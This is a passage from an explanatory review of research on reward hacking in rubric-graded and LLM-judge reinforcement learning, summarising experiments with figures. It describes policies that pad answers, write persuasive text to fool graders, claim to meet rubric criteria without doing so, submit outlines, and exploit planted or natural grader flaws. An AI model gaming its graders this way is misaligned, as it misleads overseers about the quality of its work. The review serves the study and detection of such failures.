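The gap is normally negative; for example, averages of −1.2 and −0.8 give a gap of −0.4. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write what the rubric would have asked for without being prompted. If the gap starts to widen again, the policy is moving away from such answers, regardless of how the training reward changes.

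Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. In the weak medical runs, the gap peaked at the panel's best checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps before it for the largest. Stopping at the gap's peak lowered the panel score by at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training reward was highest. Even a loss of 1.81 points is small beside the 13 points that the 7-billion-parameter policy had gained, so in these runs the gap was mainly useful for avoiding wasted training.

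The gap would mean little if the answers written with the rubric were getting worse, but the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak medical run. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score it reached through training when it couldn't. The model could already meet most of the rubrics' criteria but lacked a way to guess what they would be.

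*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) turned this observation into a training method that uses no grader. A frozen copy of the model is given the rubric, and the policy learns to match the copy's word-by-word predictions without the rubric. Across four Qwen models, the average gain was 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. Training with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored higher than the grader-free method in science (39.2 against 35.9), but the two were level in medicine.

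The gap can't detect a bad rubric. It measures whether a policy has learned to meet the rubric's criteria, so it still looks good when the policy learns bad criteria well. In both strong-grader runs, the gap and the panel's rubric score were at their best near the end of training, but by then judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### A grader that correctly applies an incomplete rubric

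Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three-model panel pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the final policy of the strong-grader run. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. In 70% of the cases where both comparisons had a clear winner, removing the rubric changed the panel's preference from the trained model to the untrained one.

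The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
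| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

This result could have occurred even if GPT-OSS-120B had graded every criterion perfectly. Comparing a training grader with a better grader on the same rubric reveals grading errors but not what the rubric omits, because both graders use the same criteria.

The four runs allow a rough estimate of how much grader error and incomplete rubrics each contributed. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science under the weak grader, and by 0.95 and 0.31 under the strong one. If the strong grader made no mistakes, grader error would explain more than half of the weak run's decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science, and incomplete rubrics would explain the rest. The strong grader did make some mistakes, so the rubrics' share is probably smaller.

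However, the judges without the rubric had instructions that favored shorter answers. They were to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The scale for factual correctness also put long answers at a disadvantage, because it counted false claims instead of measuring the share of claims that were false. Trained answers were 2.8 times as long as untrained ones, so a judge with other instructions might have rated them higher. No doctors or patients compared the trained and untrained answers.

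Later work with different judges supports the medical result but casts doubt on the science result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics over three seeds, with a different training grader. Two judges without rubrics then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so the result depended almost entirely on the judge. In creative and other writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model.

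### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the medical answers got worse because the rubrics mostly reward adding content. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two classes. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while absence-based criteria penalise undesirable content, such as errors or invented details. A rubric writer can fairly easily list what a good answer should include, but an answer can go wrong in far too many ways to list.

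| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
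| Other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gains came where a policy can earn credit most easily. Safety disclaimers, which can be boilerplate, rose by 35 points, while specific claims, which require knowledge, rose by less than 13. The overall rating fell much less on HealthBench, whose rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria.

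The correctness row doesn't fit this account easily. The trained answers did slightly better than before on the rubrics' own correctness criteria, but the panel rated them clearly worse when asked about factual correctness without the rubric. The criteria may concern particular facts that the policy got right. Alternatively, a model that marks a whole rubric in one call may check for errors less carefully than one that has to count them, in which case some of the apparent gaps in the rubrics are grader errors that the panel shares.

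The researchers also followed individual prompts through training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed no relationship with the number of these criteria met. The extra errors under the strong grader therefore seem to have come from answers saying more. The paper doesn't present these correlations as proof of a cause.

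Answers also became less accurate during training against a weak grader. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract and check the medical claims in answers from a policy trained against GPT-4o-mini. Over training, the average number of claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4 and the false share rose from 30.5% to 45.1%, which took the number of false claims per answer from about 5 to about 17. The policy trained with the grader-free method ended at 25.8 claims per answer, 35.1% of them false. GPT-5.4 checked the claims from memory, so the individual figures are uncertain, but it checked both policies the same way.

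### Attempts to test the explanation

Correcting the imbalance in the rubrics should help if that imbalance is the whole cause. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this correction with the same policy and dataset but a newer grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had tracked three frontier models more closely than GPT-OSS-120B did in a small static test. Standard rubric training with the newer grader still produced a medical model that beat the untrained one in only 3.1% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-5.4 using the same instructions as in the Scale AI study. In science, the trained model won 38.6%. The share of presence-based criteria that it met rose by 15.0 points and the absence-based share fell by 3.2, almost the same pattern as before.

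When the researchers had a model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria, the medical win rate reached only 8.5%, so the imbalance in weights can't be the full explanation. Adding two general criteria, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, gave a win rate of 4.3%. A reward that also measured what fraction of the answer was necessary and correct raised it to 68.0%. This suggests that the problem was unpenalised padding, and that two extra criteria in a long list were too few to offset it.

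*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the way the reward adds criteria together. In a weighted sum, a policy that misses the crucial decision can make up the points with easier items. The researchers tested the reward by editing the untrained model's medical answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. This is more direct evidence than a correlation because the edits changed one thing at a time.

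They then trained policies on the same criteria combined in different ways, and scored the policies' answers on physician-written criteria not used in training.

| Medical reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 |
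| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 |

Changing only the method of combination recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, while shorter answers and new weights recovered almost nothing. This is good evidence that the weighted sum does harm, but most of the loss remained, and incomplete rubrics could account for much of the rest. Grader error probably contributed too. After training, a judge from the training grader's family disagreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, passing answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, up from about a quarter before.

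All of these experiments rely on one model to grade another's answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoided this by using a task with exact answers. A policy with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could compute exactly which factors mattered. A proxy reward gave credit for citing relevant factors and did not penalise irrelevant ones, much like a rubric made entirely of presence-based criteria. Trained on this reward, the policy cited more factors, 7.4 on average instead of 6.1. Its proxy reward ended at 0.974, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training on the exact reward, which also penalised irrelevant factors, raised the true score to 0.871.

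## Graders that reason before they score

Besides using a stronger grader, as in the Scale AI experiment, another way to get better verdicts is to have the grader write out its reasoning before it gives a score, which takes more computation per answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, tested whether this helps in training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They built graders with and without written reasoning and trained policies against both. The policies trained against reasoning graders scored much higher on the study's measure of quality, but they had learned to get high scores on it that their answers didn't deserve.

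### How the experiment worked

Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a model instead of people as the standard of quality. GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason at length, scored each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9, and the researchers treated that score as correct by definition. The prompts were general chatbot requests from a public collection, and the scoring instructions put most weight on whether an answer did what the user had asked.

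The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate these scores, using about 164,000 scored answers. The non-reasoning graders learned to output a score directly. The reasoning graders first learned to reproduce the gold standard's written reasoning and score (distillation). Because of their cost, these graders went up to only 8 billion parameters. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning graders for scores close to the gold standard's. This step mainly fixed badly formatted outputs.

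Each grader then supplied the rewards for training small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, both the training grader and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

### Nearly equal on the static test

Liu and colleagues measured static agreement on 738 answers with Krippendorff's alpha:

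alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and the paper multiplies it by 100. If randomly paired scores had an average squared difference of 12, an alpha of 88 would mean that the two graders' scores had an average squared difference of 1.44, or a typical difference of 1.2 points on the 0-to-9 scale.

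Fine-tuning affected scores far more than reasoning did. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B scored 41.7 before fine-tuning and 87.8 after. The fine-tuned reasoning graders scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. A developer who relied on this test would have chosen the 14-billion-parameter grader that didn't reason over the 4-billion-parameter grader that did.

### Opposite results in training

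Every policy trained against a non-reasoning grader ended in severe reward hacking. The training grader's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold standard's scores peaked and then fell. Larger graders raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the largest grader.

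With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders, both scores rose together. The gold standard's score improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. (The smallest reasoning grader, with 1.7 billion parameters, delayed the hacking and made it milder, but its policies still got worse.)

The researchers then read about 100 answers from a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader. The policy consistently wrote text designed to convince a grader that its answer deserved a high score, instead of doing what the user asked. The scoring instructions already told the grader to give very low marks to manipulative answers, because trial runs had produced such answers. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still missed it.

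The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The table shows the resulting scores, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by a reasoning grader that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by a reasoning grader that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
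| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

In creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave both manipulative policies a higher win rate than it gave its own answers. Without the style adjustment, the policy trained on pairs reached 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of all 28 comparison models. The policies that started from the Qwen models did much worse on this benchmark, so a trick that works on one grader won't always work on another.

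### Why agreement between graders did not show quality

Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimisation because the proxy score and the gold score diverged, which only happens if the policy's tricks fail on the gold standard. The non-reasoning graders had learned to match GPT-OSS-120B's scores but not its way of reaching them, so they made mistakes that GPT-OSS-120B didn't. When policies exploited those mistakes, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them fell. The reasoning graders had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and seem to have picked up its weaknesses too, so a policy that found a shared weakness raised both scores.

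Closer imitation therefore made the failure harder to detect. A developer watching both scores would have stopped the non-reasoning runs when the gold score fell. The reasoning runs would have seemed to keep improving, and the developer would have discovered the failure only by reading the answers.

OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and similar training could have left them with similar weaknesses. GPT-4.1 may therefore not be a fully independent check, even though it used different instructions and compared answers in pairs.

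### What gave the reasoning graders their advantage

The researchers varied the graders one feature at a time. The last column describes how the gold standard scored the resulting policies.

| Grader | Static agreement | Gold-standard score in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell after a peak |
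| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, short distilled reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium distilled reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the long version |
| 4B, long distilled reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, long distilled reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | High |

Static agreement barely predicted the outcome. The grader with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it hacked it. The two 4-billion-parameter graders differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results, depending on whether they had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

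In the rubric experiment, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the grader received it both during its own training and when grading the policy. The rubrics contained useful information, since they raised the agreement of an untuned Qwen3-14B from 41.7 to 60.9, but they didn't make the fine-tuned grader any harder to exploit. That grader still gave one overall score without reasoning, so the result doesn't count against graders that check each criterion separately.

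Reasoning made the same difference for graders that compared pairs of answers. They agreed with the gold standard 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it, and only the graders that reasoned trained a policy that scored highly under the gold standard. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, so training took about six times as long, and the researchers ran it only on Llama.

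Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning grader needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to be effective. But in these experiments, a grader counts as effective if GPT-OSS-120B gives high scores to the policy it trains, and the policies with the highest scores were deceiving GPT-OSS-120B. The ablations therefore show how to train a grader that faithfully reproduces GPT-OSS-120B's judgments, including its weaknesses. The graders' reasoning may also have led to better answers before the late jump in scores, but the study has no human ratings to show this.

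Static agreement may predict so little partly because it mixes the ability to recognise which prompts tend to get good answers with the ability to tell better answers to the same prompt from worse ones. A grader can score well partly through the first ability, but only the second matters under GRPO. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes graders that are strong at the first and weak at the second. It studied graders choosing the best of several answers and included no training runs, so applying its findings to reinforcement learning is an analogy.

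The policies were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the grader gave a general quality score. A more capable policy might find such tricks sooner. A grader that checks whether an answer recommends a particular dose probably leaves less room for persuasion than one that gives a general score, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a grader's reasons matter more than its accuracy. The paper compares two graders that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and the specialised RRM-32B, which scored within a point of each other on three tests of preference accuracy. A Qwen3-8B policy improved when trained against Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained against RRM-32B, even though its reward rose steadily in both runs.

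Gemini 3 Pro compared the graders' explanations with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's came with the wrong reasons. In the paper's example, a grader correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that verdict could learn to use bullet points instead of expressing sympathy.

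Across graders, policy quality correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often a grader got both the verdict and the reasons right, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with verdict accuracy alone. The comparison includes only a few graders, and the run that collapsed may account for much of the difference. By the same check, GPT-OSS-120B had the wrong reasons for 38% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. If that is accurate, Liu and colleagues' reasoning graders learned from a model whose explanations were often unsound. But Gemini helped write the reference explanations, so the check may have marked some valid but different reasons as wrong.

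Lai and colleagues then trained graders that earned a reward only when both the verdict and the reasons matched the reference. The table shows how a Qwen3-8B policy performed after training against the 14-billion-parameter grader, with the eight benchmarks grouped by scoring method.

| Policy | Five benchmarks with checkable answers | Three benchmarks scored by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 47.4 |
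| Grader rewarded for verdicts only | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Grader rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Checking the reasons helped on both kinds of test. The checkable scores also make it unlikely that the policy had stopped doing its tasks, as Liu and colleagues' policy had. But the policy outscored the untrained model only on benchmarks judged by another language model, which it could have misled. On Arena-Hard, for example, the score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. The same doubt applies to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which also trains graders on their reasons and reports a 7% gain on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts.

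### A study in which reasoning made training worse

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking in creative writing. Its gold standard was a Qwen3-32B model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. Smaller Qwen3 graders learned to predict that model's choices, some directly and some after written reasoning. The reasoning graders were more accurate at every size on the static test. Yet training against the graders without reasoning produced the better policy, as judged by the gold standard, in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three.

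A more accurate version of a grader could be worse for training. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, the best graders had learned to judge in the same way as the gold standard. Liu and colleagues' gold standard, GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned before scoring, and their successful graders had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold standard gave its verdict directly, so their reasoning graders had no reasoning to copy and learned only from whether their verdicts were right. Liu and colleagues' reasoning graders also failed when trained that way. Raychev and colleagues say their result may reflect a resemblance to the gold standard rather than better stories, but they didn't test this.

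Their other checks give some reason to suspect this. A larger Qwen model compared the best stories from each kind of training and preferred those from training with non-reasoning graders in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy started with the same line at the point where its gold-standard score was highest.

### Answers that mislead graders from several developers

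Answers that mislead one model can also mislead models from other companies. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed this on grade-school maths problems with an answer key. Qwen3-4B wrote answers, graded them without seeing the key, and trained on those grades. Zhou suppressed its step-by-step working to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other models then graded the same answers.

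| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training grader | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Requiring graders from three developers to agree that an answer was correct still let through more than half of the wrong answers. After the policy was trained to satisfy all three, Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in that training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The problem was worst where the policy was usually wrong. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it was right more than 80% of the time, and the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that were correct shrank to about nine percentage points.

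These answers are also harder for a person to spot than the ones in Liu and colleagues' study. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on similar problems and gives an example in which every step is right except the last addition. Wang's graders answered yes or no without reasoning, and the larger ones were harder to exploit. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy raised the acceptance rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter grader from 68% to 100% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Against a 7-billion-parameter grader from the same family, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

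Graders from different developers can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Yue and Vance trained models to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. One strict grader rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. After training, a Llama model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had got right before, none of which had appeared in training. A majority vote of five graders did almost as much damage. When one grader rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The problem did not show in the model's overall accuracy or its rate of "I don't know" answers.

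Zhou's study suggests that reasoning protects a grader only if the reasoning doesn't start from the answer under review. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution before judging, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A grader that works independently and requires an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

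Writing a solution before grading works only if the grader can solve the problem. When Zhou had graders pick the best of 16 programs, writing a solution first helped the larger graders but made the smallest one worse. The method also requires answers that can match exactly, but two good essays on the same subject may have almost nothing in common. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is already instructed to write its own answer before it judges, and Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy still scored 86.2%.

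## Which grader biases models exploit, and which repairs help

In most of the experiments so far, researchers saw real quality fall and then had to work out which weakness in the grader the policy had exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead gave a grader a known bias and watched for when a policy started to exploit it. The team, from Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities, calls this setup CHERRL.

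### A grader with a planted bias

Two copies of Qwen3.5-27B score every answer. One applies the rubric as usual and gives a clean score from 0 to 1. The other only looks for a chosen feature, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself, and its verdict adds a bonus:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

An answer with a clean score of 0.6 earns 1.1 if it praises itself, more than a perfect answer earns without the praise. "Clean" means only that the score includes no bonus, and the grader that assigns it presumably has biases of its own. In a small check, two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by the same rubrics, and their scores were close to the grader's, differing by 0.095 on average.

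The four planted biases favoured certain words, blessing phrases, a fixed format and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on one bias at a time, using prompts from either HealthBench or VerInstruct, an instruction-following collection. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, but never took up blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features appear too rarely in such answers for the policy to have learned them.

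The researchers dated the start of hacking by finding the first step at which two measures each passed a threshold: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Prompts | Bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
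| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Tone (blessing phrases) | 68 | 1.02 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |

The odds ratio measures how the feature was associated with good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) during the first 60 steps. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a good answer by the odds of finding it in any other answer, so a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. If 10% of good answers and 17% of the others contained self-praise, the ratio would be (10/90) ÷ (17/83), or about 0.54.

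Biases with higher ratios were generally exploited sooner. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that when a feature appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with the qualities that make those answers good, so it spreads even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared mostly in worse answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it.

Six runs are thin evidence for this link, and the researchers' own follow-up weakens it. They repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the link held each time, but their figures contradict this. At both sizes, the HealthBench word bias had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format bias, yet the policy exploited it more than 180 steps earlier. Different prompts may explain part of that gap. Bonus size clearly mattered too, since on HealthBench the policy started to exploit the word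 bias at step 133 with the smallest bonus and at step 70 with the largest.

### The damage, and how to detect it

The bias that took longest to find did the most harm. The table shows the trained models' scores on HealthBench and, for the VerInstruct runs, on IFBench, which tests instruction following.

| Training reward | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
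| Bias towards certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bias towards blessing phrases | 43.2 | No hacking |
| Bias towards a format | No hacking | 27.3 |
| Bias towards self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On HealthBench, the policies that learned favoured words or phrases still finished training with slightly higher scores than the untrained model, while the policy that learned self-praise scored 11.3 points lower than one from clean training. A developer who inspected the self-praise run at step 400 would have seen no sign of the problem.

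Some benchmarks would have missed the damage even at the end. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy that had learned self-praise was the most damaged model but scored highest, at 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. These differences are small. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards the same features as the biased grader.

They also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores. In four runs, its estimate of the start fell within the range given by the different thresholds, and in the other two it was five or six steps early. Each search cost about five cents. Two simpler monitors, which read a few sampled answers at a time, missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to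 ask" looks normal, and only a comparison with earlier answers reveals that the phrase has spread. However, the team tested these detectors only on runs where hacking had occurred, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

If rarity protected the grader in the two CHERRL runs without hacking, how often a policy already writes something should help to predict what it exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on flaws that graders already had. Their graders compare a maths answer with a reference answer, and some of them accept junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of junk, the researchers calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it would earn per step at the start of training:

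exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the grader accepts

In one of the study's experiments, the policy first exploited the more common of two patterns, although the grader accepted it 61% of the time and the other 90% of the time. A more common pattern can earn more total reward despite a lower acceptance rate. For example, if the first pattern appeared in 2% of the 256 answers in a training step, it would earn about 3.1 rewards, while the second would earn only about 1.2 if it appeared in 0.5% of them.

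Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. An audit that measured only how often the grader wrongly accepted each pattern would therefore have picked the wrong one in half of those runs. The grader's overall accuracy was no better a guide. One grader had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it came from had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% and accepted "{" on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

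Hacking occurred only on hard problems. This may be because GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded. In a group of eight, the advantage is about 2.5 if only one answer is rewarded, but about 0.5 each if six are. On a hard problem, a junk answer that fools the grader is often the only one rewarded, so it gets the larger advantage.

The researchers had to add junk patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data because the untrained policy wrote them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. They did not have to plant them in the grader. Control runs without this fine-tuning step showed no hacking in 300 steps. The study therefore predicts which loophole a policy will exploit first, given that the policy already uses several. It provides less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model writing "{" is also very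 different from a medical model that pads its answers, although a developer could measure exposure for padding in the same way.

Lyu and colleagues also tested a repair in four runs, using a rule to reject one of the patterns. Each time, the policy exploited a different pattern instead. Exposure had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Self-praise also occurs in real rubric training. Wang and colleagues cite six earlier projects, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), for reports of padding, flattery, self-praise and similar tricks. One of the clearest cases comes from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later study at New York University and Meta. It compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric training, both using a larger teacher model that can see the rubric. In ordinary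 fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and learns to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions, as in Rezaei and colleagues' grader-free method. After either method, the student trains with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

After 600 training steps on science questions, the fine-tuned student had learned to state in its answers that they met the requirements. When a task asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that its answer contained the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". This answer got full marks, while the distilled student's answer, which gave actual formulas, scored 0.648.

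A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned student's answers and 1.7% of the distilled student's. The researchers had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The fine-tuned student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled student's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Before the regrading, all eight answers had received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the policy could no longer learn from the rubric score on those prompts.

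The student probably learned to claim compliance from the teacher. The teacher was instructed to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have included such claims, which the student then copied. This would fit Lyu and colleagues' account, because fine-tuning would have made the student write the claims often enough for the grader's mistakes to reinforce them. The researchers offer a similar explanation but didn't test it directly.

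Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem, as the fine-tuned student in a second run learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote notes such as "Provide a quantitative example" and earned 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a rule for spotting outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

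In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained on their own grading of stories inserted stray symbols and non-English tokens into the text. One story says a reporter "had covered small-town oddities for" and then continues with a string of punctuation marks. Ordinary rubric training also raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58. The paper's own method, which compares stories in pairs and introduces the rubric in stages, lowered it to 7.52. A program counts the repetitions, so persuasive text can't lower the measure, but less repetition doesn't make a story good.

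### Telling the grader what to reject

The regrading results suggest that developers could use stricter grading instructions from the start, since Qwen3-32B could recognise an empty claim once its instructions described the trick. But the regraded answers came from a policy that had never trained against those instructions, so the repair might not work on a policy that had. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, repeated warnings about manipulation didn't stop GPT-OSS-120B from rewarding it.

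Developers can also write the warning into the rubric. *AdvancedIF* (He and colleagues, 2025) does this for instruction following, with a fixed set of criteria that penalise known failures. Yang and colleagues point out that somebody has to write these criteria. In other work, one added item stopped the checklist-trained model from writing overviews instead of answers, but Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria against padding and error had almost no effect. The overview item named a specific trick that the researchers had already seen. Such a criterion works much like Lyu and colleagues' blocking rule, and the policy can still learn other tricks.

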